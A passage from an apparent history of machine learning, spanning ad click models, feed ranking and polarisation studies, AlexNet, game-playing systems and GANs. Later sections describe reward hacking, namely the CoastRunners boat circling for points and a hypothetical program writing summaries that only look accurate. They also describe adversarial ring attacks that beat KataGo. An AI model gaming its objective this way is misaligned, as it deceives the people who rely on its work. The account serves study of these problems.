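Suppose that B's true click rate is 5%, but its first few hundred views drew unusually few clicks and the model now predicts 3%. A's score is $20 per thousand views and B's is $15, so A wins every auction. B gets no more views, so the model gets no data to correct its mistake, and the underestimate can last as long as the ad does. Overestimates tend to correct themselves, because if the model had overestimated B, B would have won auctions, its views without clicks would have entered the training data, and the prediction would have fallen.

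The remedy is to explore, which means sometimes showing an ad because the model has little data on it. This usually costs money, since most such ads are worse than the current winner. Bing's stored ranges helped because they made it possible to distinguish ads with a low click rate from ads that few people had seen. McMahan and colleagues computed a rougher measure of uncertainty from how many times each input had appeared. They also warned that the feedback loop makes it impossible to guarantee the effect of a calibration step without strong extra assumptions.

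Bottou and colleagues showed how misleading the resulting records can be. In three hours of Bing searches, users clicked the second ad on the page 7.5% of the time when the ad above it had a high predicted click rate, and 6.2% of the time when that prediction was low. A popular top ad therefore appeared to help the one below. But when they also divided the pages by the second ad's own predicted click rate, the result reversed in both groups. Among second ads with low predictions, the click rate was 4.8% under a popular top ad and 5.1% under an unpopular one. Among those with high predictions, the rates were 15.6% and 18.1%. As with the beer and nappies, a third factor probably produced the first pattern, since people who are searching for something to buy click more on every ad.

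A model that took the top ad into account would probably predict clicks more accurately. Bottou and colleagues thought it might still lose money, because it would lower the predictions for second ads on the pages where people want to buy. More of these ads would miss the threshold for the main column and appear at the side of the page, where fewer people notice them. The usual test is to give the new version to some randomly chosen users. But advertisers change their bids in response, and an auction involves several of them at once, so it is hard to randomise both sides of the market.

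### From clicks to watch time

A feed on a social network or video site has no auction among its ordinary posts. The company predicts several things the user might do with each post and adds them up with weights:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + …

Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while an angrier post has a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. If both actions have a weight of 1, the first post ranks higher, with a score of 0.11 against 0.09. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, the second ranks higher, with 0.54 against 0.20. The company's choice of weights decides which post people see, even though the predictions are the same. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that Twitter's system in April 2023 used predictions of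 ten kinds of engagement, including staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes YouTube's system from the mid-2010s. The system worked in two stages, because no program could closely examine millions of videos each time somebody opened the site. The first stage picked a few hundred candidates. It gave every video a list of numbers, much like the lists for films in the Netflix Prize, and averaged the lists of the videos a person had watched. A neural network turned this average, the person's searches and other facts into a list for that person, and the program looked for videos whose lists matched it. The second stage ranked the candidates using hundreds of further inputs.

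YouTube ranked videos by predicted watch time, because ranking by the chance of a click favoured videos with misleading titles that people soon abandoned. The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) summarises the method, a logistic regression in which each click is weighted by the time watched. Suppose a cookery video gets 20 clicks in 1,000 showings and people watch for five minutes each time, while a misleading one gets 80 clicks and people leave after half a minute. The misleading video has the higher click rate, 8% against 2%. The weighted model learns the ratio of minutes watched to showings without a click, which is 100/980, or 0.10, for the cookery video and 40/920, or 0.04, for the other. These are close to the true averages of 0.10 and 0.04 minutes per showing, because most showings do not lead to a click.

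Watch time is a better proxy for user satisfaction than clicks because a deceptive title cannot raise it as easily. But the YouTube engineers acknowledged that they rarely observed whether a user was satisfied.

The engineers also had to stop the system from favouring old videos, which had more viewing history. They included the age of each training example as an input, then set it to zero when making recommendations so that the model would predict for the present. The model had about a billion parameters and learned from hundreds of billions of examples.

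### "Arrested?"

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, found that a Google search for her name brought up an ad with the text "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?". The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sold public records and had no arrest record for her. Some women with names such as Jill did have arrest records in the company's database, but searches for their names brought up neutral ads.

To test whether this was a pattern, Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, used first names that earlier studies had found were given mainly to black or mainly to white babies. She searched for 2,184 full names of real people with those first names on two websites that carried Google's ads. For names such as DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine, ads suggesting an arrest appeared in 81–86% of searches on one site and 92–95% on the other. For names such as Geoffrey, Jill and Emma, the word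 "arrest" appeared in 23–29% of searches on one site and 0–60% on the other.

These figures come from names at the two ends of the range. Across all the names on the site with more ads, a black-identifying name was 25% more likely to bring up an ad suggesting an arrest, a statistically significant difference. There were exceptions, such as Dustin, a mostly white name with arrest ads in 81% and 100% of searches. The ads appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for that name.

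Sweeney could not see inside the auction, so her study does not establish the cause. Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same texts for groups of surnames and had not chosen them by first name. If so, a click model alone could have produced the difference. Suppose users click the arrest text 2.2% of the time and the neutral text 2.0% of the time when they search for one group of names, with the rates reversed for another group. A system that always shows the text with the higher click rate will show the arrest text for every search in the first group and for none in the second. A slight prejudice among users would then completely separate the ads shown for the two groups, even if nobody at either company intended it. The click predictions could be perfectly calibrated, so the usual tests of the model would show nothing wrong.

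### Do ranked feeds make people more hostile?

The best-studied worry about feeds is that ranking posts by engagement favours political anger and so increases hostility between supporters of different parties, which researchers call affective polarisation. The effect of ranking is hard to measure because people choose whom to follow, and an angry feed may just reflect those choices.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking system would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The participants answered questions about every tweet, in random order. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more animosity towards the other political side (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side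 (by 0.17). A standard deviation here measures how much answers about the chronological tweets normally vary.

For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall they slightly preferred the ranked tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. So for politics, at least, engagement was a poor guide to what users said they wanted.

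A simulation by Milli and colleagues suggests that ranking feeds by what people say they want would solve only part of the problem. From the twenty or so tweets each participant saw in the study, they built a feed of the ten that the participant had rated most highly. This feed had less anger and animosity, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The simulation had few tweets to choose from, and the engagement system had picked about half of them.

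The largest experiment on whether these feeds change people's attitudes found little evidence that they do. Around the 2020 American presidential election, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to give some consenting users a chronological feed for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Users with chronological feeds spent less time on the platforms, but their affective polarisation did not change detectably. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook, so effects in different directions may have cancelled out. Milli and colleagues add that the experiment changed what some people read, but people writing posts still had the same reasons to seek engagement, so it could not measure what would happen if the whole platform changed and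 people began to write differently.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a narrower experiment on 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X (formerly Twitter). Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder the feed as it loaded, so the experiment did not need the company's cooperation. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working with the other party, and a post with at least four counted as hostile. After three days without changes, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. These changes lasted a week. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

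Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more were 2.5 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these effects to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan dislike in the United States. The effects went in opposite directions, as one would expect if the posts caused them, and about three-quarters of participants had noticed no change in their experience of X. However, both intervals come close to zero, and the final survey was only a day after the experiment ended. By then, the changes in anger and sadness that people reported while scrolling had disappeared.

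The results of the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Guess and colleagues replaced the whole ranking system, which altered the feed in several ways at once, while Piccardi and colleagues changed only how many hostile posts people saw. A 91% cut in hostile posts produced a shift of two points, and replacing a ranking system changes the number of hostile posts by much less. Piccardi and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that hostile posts affect feelings, at least for a week during an election campaign, but they do not show how much X's ranking had been contributing to polarisation.

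The studies conflict more directly on whether engagement ranking favours hostility. In Piccardi and colleagues' data, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. Milli and colleagues had found more animosity in the ranked feed. Both findings could be right, because the system may have changed between 2023 and 2024 and the two teams defined hostility differently. Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant effect of either change on reposts, likes or time spent on X. If larger studies confirm this, a platform could show fewer hostile posts without losing much engagement.

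### AlexNet and the rush to hire

Google's click model had billions of parameters in 2013, but only one layer, which multiplied each input by a weight and added up the results. The network that changed the field, later known as AlexNet, had about 60 million parameters in eight layers. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered it in an image-recognition contest in 2012 and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

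They trained it on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, an academic collection sorted into categories by paid online workers. The first layer applies small filters across the picture and learns to respond to edges and patches of colour. Each later layer detects combinations of the previous layer's responses, and the last gives a probability for each of 1,000 categories. Training minimised log loss, as it did for the click models, but with 1,000 possible answers instead of two. Because training adjusts all the layers together, nobody has to specify which combinations matter. The winning entry's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the best rival entry.

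The three researchers then formed a company with no products and auctioned it. According to Cade Metz's history *Genius Makers* (2021), the bidders included Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. Facebook opened a laboratory in December 2013 under Yann LeCun, a neural-network researcher who kept his professorship at New York University. A month later Google bought DeepMind, the London company that later built the Go program AlphaGo, for a reported £400 million.

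*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that about 70% of new American AI PhDs went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. This affects who can check the systems, because a university that cannot afford to build a large model depends on a company for access to one, as Guess and colleagues depended on Meta.

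It is less obvious why companies that sold advertising wanted this research, since it did not immediately help them predict clicks. McMahan and colleagues tried dropout, a technique from Hinton's group, also used in AlexNet, that randomly switches off parts of a model during training. It never improved their predictions and usually made them worse. They suspected the reason was that clicks are noisy and most inputs are zero for any given ad, whereas every part of a picture contains some information. The research did improve other products, such as speech recognition, photo search and, by 2016, YouTube's recommendations, which brought in more users to see ads. The companies also had a lot of cash and were competing for a small number of specialists, many of whom wanted to keep publishing. They probably made the purchases as much from fear of losing those people as from any forecast of revenue.

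The name "artificial intelligence" came back into use during these years. McMahan and colleagues had listed their 2013 paper under "online advertising, data mining, large-scale learning", with no mention of AI. Facebook called its new laboratory Facebook AI Research, and in 2016 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a move to an "AI first" world. The name later spread to the older commercial systems. By 2024 Piccardi and colleagues called feed-ranking systems "social media AIs", though these systems still mainly predicted engagement.

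### The best minds of a generation

Jeff Hammerbacher, who had built Facebook's early data team, complained to Bloomberg Businessweek in 2011 that "the best minds of my generation" were thinking about how to make people click ads, and added, "That sucks." He thought their talent was being wasted. Some of the cleverest people in computing were working on improvements such as making an ad auction's click predictions 1% better, and it is hard to say how much that benefits the world.

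People often reply that this work built what later AI needed, and there is some evidence for this. McMahan and colleagues noted that their training method resembled one the Google Brain team used for deep networks, in which many machines work on different parts of the data and update a shared set of parameters. They also gave each parameter its own step size, so that the weight for a rare word could still change a lot after the weights for common words had settled. This reduced one measure of ranking error by 11.2%, when they considered 1% a large gain. Most large neural networks are now trained with separate step sizes too. Researchers also moved from advertising to other AI work, including Thore Graepel, who led the paper on Bing's click predictor and later worked on AlphaGo.

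But advertising contributed little to the breakthrough itself. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in under a week on two graphics cards that Nvidia had designed for video games. Canadian public money, some of it from a research programme on neural computation that began in 2004, had helped keep Hinton's group going when neural networks were unfashionable. Google's best-known early deep learning experiment, a network that learned to detect cats in stills from YouTube in 2012, used 16,000 processor cores. A year later a team from Stanford and Nvidia trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics cards, which were cheap and better suited to this work than ordinary processors.

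Advertising mattered more after 2012, when it paid for salaries and computers on a scale that no university could match. That contribution answers Hammerbacher's complaint only if the money and talent would otherwise have gone somewhere less useful, which nobody can know. The research also didn't depend on advertising alone. Microsoft, which earned most of its money from software, was working on neural networks for speech before AlexNet. OpenAI began in 2015 with pledges from wealthy donors, and one of its first hires, Sutskever, left Google to join it.

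## Systems that learn to play games, 1992–2019

DeepMind and OpenAI spent much of their early effort on games, although neither company planned to sell a game-playing program. The rules of chess determine who won, whereas the designers of a social media feed have to guess from clicks and time spent whether a user is satisfied. A computer can also use the rules to simulate the game, so a program can practise on millions of games, and losing them does no harm. Tesauro (1995) warned in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that other work may lack this advantage. Someone who trains a program to trade shares, for example, may have only a fixed set of historical prices.

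### Deep Blue and TD-Gammon

IBM built programs for chess and backgammon in the 1990s, using nearly opposite methods. Its chess program, Deep Blue, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in May 1997, mainly by looking ahead as Samuel's checkers program did, but much faster. Its special-purpose chips examined 100 to 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue scored positions using about 8,000 features, most of which the team created and tuned by hand (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2002, *Deep Blue*).

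Deep search works badly in backgammon because of the dice. Each turn has 21 possible throws with about 20 legal moves for each, which makes several hundred branches, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. Gerald Tesauro's program, TD-Gammon, instead used a neural network to estimate the chance of each result from the board position. The program scored the position that each legal move would lead to and chose the move with the best score. It trained by playing both sides, starting from random parameters.

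The difficulty was that the result came only at the end of the game, dozens of moves after the decisions that caused it. Temporal-difference learning deals with this by moving each estimate towards the one that follows it:

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ₌₁ᵗ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ.

Here Yₜ is the estimate at step t, w is the network's parameters, α is a small step size, and ∇Yₖ is how much the estimate for position k changes with each parameter. Suppose the network gives White a 60% chance of winning, and after the next move it gives White 50%. The difference of −0.10 lowers the estimate for the earlier position. If λ is 0.5, the position one step earlier gets half as much correction, and the one before it gets a quarter. At the end of the game the actual result replaces the next estimate, so if White wins from a position that the network had put at 90%, the difference is +0.10. Only this last correction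 is based on the actual result, and over many games its influence spreads back towards the opening.

A version of TD-Gammon given only the positions of the checkers played 200,000 games against itself and became about as strong as Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games. When he added the features he had hand-designed for Neurogammon, TD-Gammon became much stronger than any previous program. In 1991 it lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players, and a later version lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. TD-Gammon also changed how people played, as a risky move called slotting, which experts had used on certain opening throws for 30 years, almost disappeared from tournaments after the program's analysis favoured a different move.

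TD-Gammon's estimates of a position's value were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, although choosing between good moves required much finer distinctions. But the positions it compared were very similar, so the errors were similar too and mostly cancelled out.

Tesauro thought the dice had helped because they forced the program into varied positions. He warned that in a game without dice, a program that practises against itself might reach only a narrow range of positions and develop "some horrible strategy" that works only in those positions. Other researchers had already found such failures in checkers and Go.

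### Atari games from the screen

Tesauro's best version still used features that he had designed for backgammon. DeepMind's DQN, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) describe in *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learned Atari video games from the picture on the screen. Its input was the last four frames, in grey and reduced to 84 by 84 pixels, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. For each possible joystick action a, the network produced a number Q(s, a), the total future reward it predicted after taking that action on screen s, with later rewards counting for less. Training reduced the squared error

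(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²,

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next screen, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ was 0.99. Suppose an action earns 1 point and the best action on the next screen has a value of 5. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, and if the network had predicted 5.5, training raises that prediction. As in TD-Gammon, the program learns from its own later estimate.

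Such training can easily become unstable. Successive screens are nearly identical, so DeepMind stored about a million recent steps of play and trained on random samples from them. It also calculated the targets with an older copy of the network, which it replaced only occasionally, so that the targets would not move with every adjustment to the network.

Mnih and colleagues tested DQN on 49 games with the same network design and settings. DQN learned each game from scratch over 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. On 29 games it scored more than 75% of what a professional games tester achieved after about two hours' practice. It was far better than the tester at Breakout and pinball, but scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull before earning any points. DQN explored by sometimes pressing buttons at random, which almost never got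 it that far, so it had no reward to learn from.

Even here, the program's objective was a proxy for the game's score. The researchers counted any gain in points as +1 and any loss as −1 so that the same settings would work for every game. As a result, the program could not distinguish a 10-point target from a 500-point one.

### How AlphaGo chooses a move

Go is harder to search than chess because it has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with 35. The Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo* explains that Go positions are also harder to judge. A chess program can roughly judge a position by counting pieces, but all stones in Go are worth the same, and what matters is which groups survive. In 2006 Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many quick random games from a position and concentrates on the moves that win most often. Programs using this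 method could beat top professionals, but only with a head start of four stones.

DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks to this search. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe the stages in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*:

1. A policy network learned from 30 million positions to predict where a strong human player would move. It was right 57% of the time.
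2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from games it won more likely.
3. The improved copy played 30 million games against itself. One position from each game, with the eventual winner as its label, trained a value network to estimate who would win.
4. During a match, the search used the policy network to suggest moves and the value network, together with quick playouts, to judge where they led.

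AlphaGo took its suggested moves from the network that imitated people, because that network worked better in the search than its stronger copy. The researchers thought this was because people consider a more varied set of promising moves.

At each step the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average result of the lines tried so far through move a, P(a) is the probability from the policy network, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the total number of tries from the position, and c sets how much to explore. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 tries among three candidates:

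| Move | P | n | Q | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 79 | 0.52 | 0.075 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.650 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.333 | 0.733 |

Move A has the highest average, but the search tries C next because it has explored C very little. If the new line gives C a winning chance of 0.10, C's average falls to 0.30 and its total to 0.55, so the search tries B next. If the line gives 0.90, C's average rises to 0.57 and its total to 0.82, so the search continues with C. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often, since a high average from a few tries may be luck.

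AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recalls the 37th move of the second game, which commentators said no human would play. The engineers found that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. P in the formula was tiny, but the lines that the search tried went well. Lee won the fourth game with a move to which AlphaGo gave the same odds, according to SMARTmania. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis said afterwards that AlphaGo had made a mistake on its next move, but that its estimate of its chances of winning did not fall until about eight moves later.

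### AlphaZero

In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without human games. It started from random play, and after three days it won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol. *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm that Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) described AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

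One network now gives both a probability p(a) for each move and a value v, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The program plays against itself, searching before every move. Training then reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a),

plus a penalty on large parameters. Here z is the actual result and π(a) is the share of the search's tries that went to move a. Suppose the search in the example ends with 200 tries for A, 120 for B and 480 for C. Training then moves the network's probabilities from 60%, 30% and 10% towards 25%, 15% and 60%. The next search starts from these better suggestions, finds still better moves, and supplies the next set of targets.

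AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. It also won 91% of its games against the shogi program Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero. Training for chess took about nine hours, but it used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games.

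### Poker and hidden cards

The search in AlphaZero assumes that both players can see the whole position. Poker players can't see each other's cards, so the value of a bet depends on how the opponent interprets it, which depends in turn on what the player would have done with other cards. Suppose a player bets 100 chips into a pot of 100. The opponent risks 100 to win 200, so calling is better than folding only if more than a third of such bets are bluffs. A good player therefore has to bluff at about that rate, and unpredictably.

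Programs can learn such rates by minimising regret, which is how much better another action would have done. Suppose a program calls a bet and loses 2 chips, when folding would have lost 1 and raising would have won 3. Its regret is 1 for folding and 5 for raising. The program keeps a running total of regret for each action and next time chooses in proportion to the positive totals, so it folds with probability 1/6 and raises with probability 5/6. If raising then does badly, its total falls.

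Counterfactual regret minimisation does this for every combination of the player's cards and the betting so far, averaging over the cards the opponent might hold. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy approaches an equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat in the long run. The bound on how much an opponent could gain shrinks with the square root of the number of practice rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

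Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, of Carnegie Mellon University, used this method in Libratus. In January 2017 it beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, winning about $1.8 million in chips over 120,000 hands. It calculated a rough strategy for the whole game beforehand, then a more detailed one for the hand in progress. Each night it worked out responses to bet sizes that the professionals had used to probe for weaknesses. Pluribus (2019) beat professionals at six-player tables over 10,000 hands, and its training would have cost less than $150 in rented computing. The guarantee about equilibrium does not cover six players, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well comes from its results. Brown later worked on Cicero, which plays a board game that involves negotiating in English.

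### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In video games such as Dota 2 and StarCraft II, players make thousands of decisions in real time while some information is hidden from them. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that controlled a team of five characters. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0, then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

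These matches allowed only 17 of the game's 117 characters and left out items that let a player control several units at once. The program received data directly from the game instead of reading the screen. Because a game lasts about 45 minutes, OpenAI also gave it small rewards along the way for actions such as collecting gold and killing opponents. These rewards helped it learn, but they put human guesses about good play back into the objective.

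DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, beat two professionals 5–0 each in matches shown in January 2019. It played only one of the game's three races, on one map, and could see all the visible parts of the map at once, whereas a person has to move a camera. A version that had to move the camera lost a live game to one of the same players. *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a later system that used a camera and was limited in how fast it could act. It ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official server with all three races.

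AlphaStar started by imitating human games and then trained in a league. DeepMind trained some programs in the league, called exploiters, only to find weaknesses in the main ones. It added them because ordinary self-play can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, with each new strategy beating the last but losing to an older one.

### One method, many separate players

Thomas Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that researchers mastered chess only with techniques that had little relevance to other tasks. That is true of Deep Blue but much less so of AlphaZero, whose designers used one method for three games with few changes. DeepMind's MuZero, first described in 2019, extended the method to Atari games and learned a model of how each game works instead of searching with rules its designers supplied.

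But these general methods produced narrow systems. The AlphaZero network trained on chess could not play shogi, and AlphaStar had a separate network for each race. *Schema Networks* (Kansky et al., 2017) showed that a program trained on Breakout by a successor to DQN's method played far worse when the paddle was moved slightly higher on the screen, a change a person would hardly notice. The successes in games were strong evidence that computers could find excellent strategies without human examples, given a simulator and a clear score, but weak evidence about work that offers neither. Broad competence in one trained system came instead from language models, some of which can also play games.

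### The boat that circled for points

*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a program that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the player scores by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI trained the program on the score, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

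In a made-up example, each target is worth 10 points. A boat that finishes the race in 100 seconds and hits 30 targets on the way earns 300 points. A boat that instead keeps hitting the same three targets, which reappear every 8 seconds, earns 375 points in the same time and can continue.

Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking. The program scores well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. As in Samuel's example of give-away checkers, training worked as it should, and with a better method the program would only have found the lagoon sooner.

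The problem in this game was probably just a bad choice of reward, and OpenAI could probably have fixed it by rewarding progress along the course. But designers can only fix a loophole that they foresee or notice afterwards. A program that gained points by writing summaries that merely looked accurate would be much harder to notice than a burning boat.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities, lists reward hacking among five practical problems and illustrates them with a cleaning robot. If the robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, it might hide a mess under a cover. It might also knock over a vase because going round it takes longer, which the paper calls a negative side effect. Scalable oversight is the problem of training the robot when its owner has time to check only a little of its work. Safe exploration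 means learning without disastrous experiments, such as putting a wet mop in a socket. Habits learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor, which is an example of distributional shift.

Work on games avoided several of these problems. AlphaZero could explore safely because losing a game did no harm, and it needed no overseer because the rules determined the result. Its success is therefore little evidence of whether these problems can be solved elsewhere.

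### Beating superhuman Go programs

A Go program's objective has no loophole like the one in CoastRunners, since winning is exactly what people want from it. The program can still fail in positions that were rare in its training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for such failures in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero.

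Researchers trained an opponent that played only against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its replies. The first successful opponent beat KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer rules. Training this opponent took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule about passing to block this tactic and trained another opponent.

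The new adversary led the Go program KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. Training the adversary took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is well beyond human strength. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

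The opponent was so bad at Go that amateurs could beat it. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the opponent's game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would normally let a professional beat anyone.

KataGo's developers then started a small share of its practice games from positions containing such rings. The original attack soon stopped working, but Wang and colleagues trained their attacking program further and it began to win again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried two other repairs. First, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. Second, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer.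 KataGo's network, like AlexNet, uses small filters that process one neighbourhood at a time, and its developer suspected that it had learned a local rule for whether a group is safe, which failed on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each repair.

| Repaired program | Attacker's win rate | Positions searched per move by the program |
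|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| The same with more training, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same with newer attacks added, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

All of these attacks used rings. Tseng and colleagues write that the differences between the rings are subtle to people and hardly change how difficult the rings are to defend against, but a program trained against one shape often failed against the next. They also found a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

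The repairs did help. The December 2023 version lost only 27% of games when it searched 65,536 positions per move, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI. An attacker trained from an early starting point against the nine-round version won 81% of games when that version searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. In that procedure, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so finding attacks with less computing might make the defence more thorough. The attackers also had the advantage of practising against a program that did not change, whereas Libratus changed its strategy every night.

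Since the vision transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own habits may never need to learn what a ring is, and Tesauro had a similar worry in 1995. Tseng and colleagues have not shown this directly. They suggest trying methods that train against more varied opponents, as AlphaStar's league did.

In ordinary play KataGo is still far stronger than any human. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports, but he said he could not be confident of doing so consistently. The head start was worth about 18 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. Shin had spent months preparing, and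 some analysts had thought he might need a six-stone head start.

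## Systems that make pictures, music and video, 2014–2026

A new picture has no right answer to check it against, whereas a game of Go has a winner and every photograph that AlexNet learned from had a label. Researchers who wanted programs to make pictures therefore needed training tasks that had right answers and would also teach a network to produce convincing ones. They built most of these tasks from existing recognition methods.

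The most direct way to make a picture with a trained recogniser is to keep its parameters fixed and adjust the pixels instead, starting from random ones, until the network gives "cat" a high probability. The result rarely looks like a cat. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) searched for pictures that a recogniser would classify with more than 99% confidence, and many of those they found looked to people like static or abstract patterns. The recogniser had learned only what separates cats from other things in real photographs, and its training had included no static.

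### Two networks in competition

One remedy is to keep training the recogniser on the fakes. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks together. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z into a picture. The discriminator, D, takes a picture and estimates the chance that it came from the training data and not from G. Both train on the same quantity,

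V(D, G) = E[ln D(x)] + E[ln(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x is a real picture and E means the average over many examples. Training adjusts D to raise V and G to lower it. Suppose D gives real pictures a 90% chance of being real and generated ones 20%. Then V is ln 0.9 + ln 0.8, or −0.33. If G improves until D can do no better than guess, D gives every picture 50% and V falls to −1.39.

For any given generator, the best possible discriminator is

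D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

If a certain kind of picture makes up 3% of the real data and 1% of G's output, D should give such a picture a 75% probability of being real, and G can lower V by making that kind more often. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that V is lowest only when G reproduces the distribution of the training data exactly, and that training reaches this point if the networks can represent any function and D is always at its best. Goodfellow later cautioned in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that such results do not apply in practice, because real training adjusts the parameters of particular networks.

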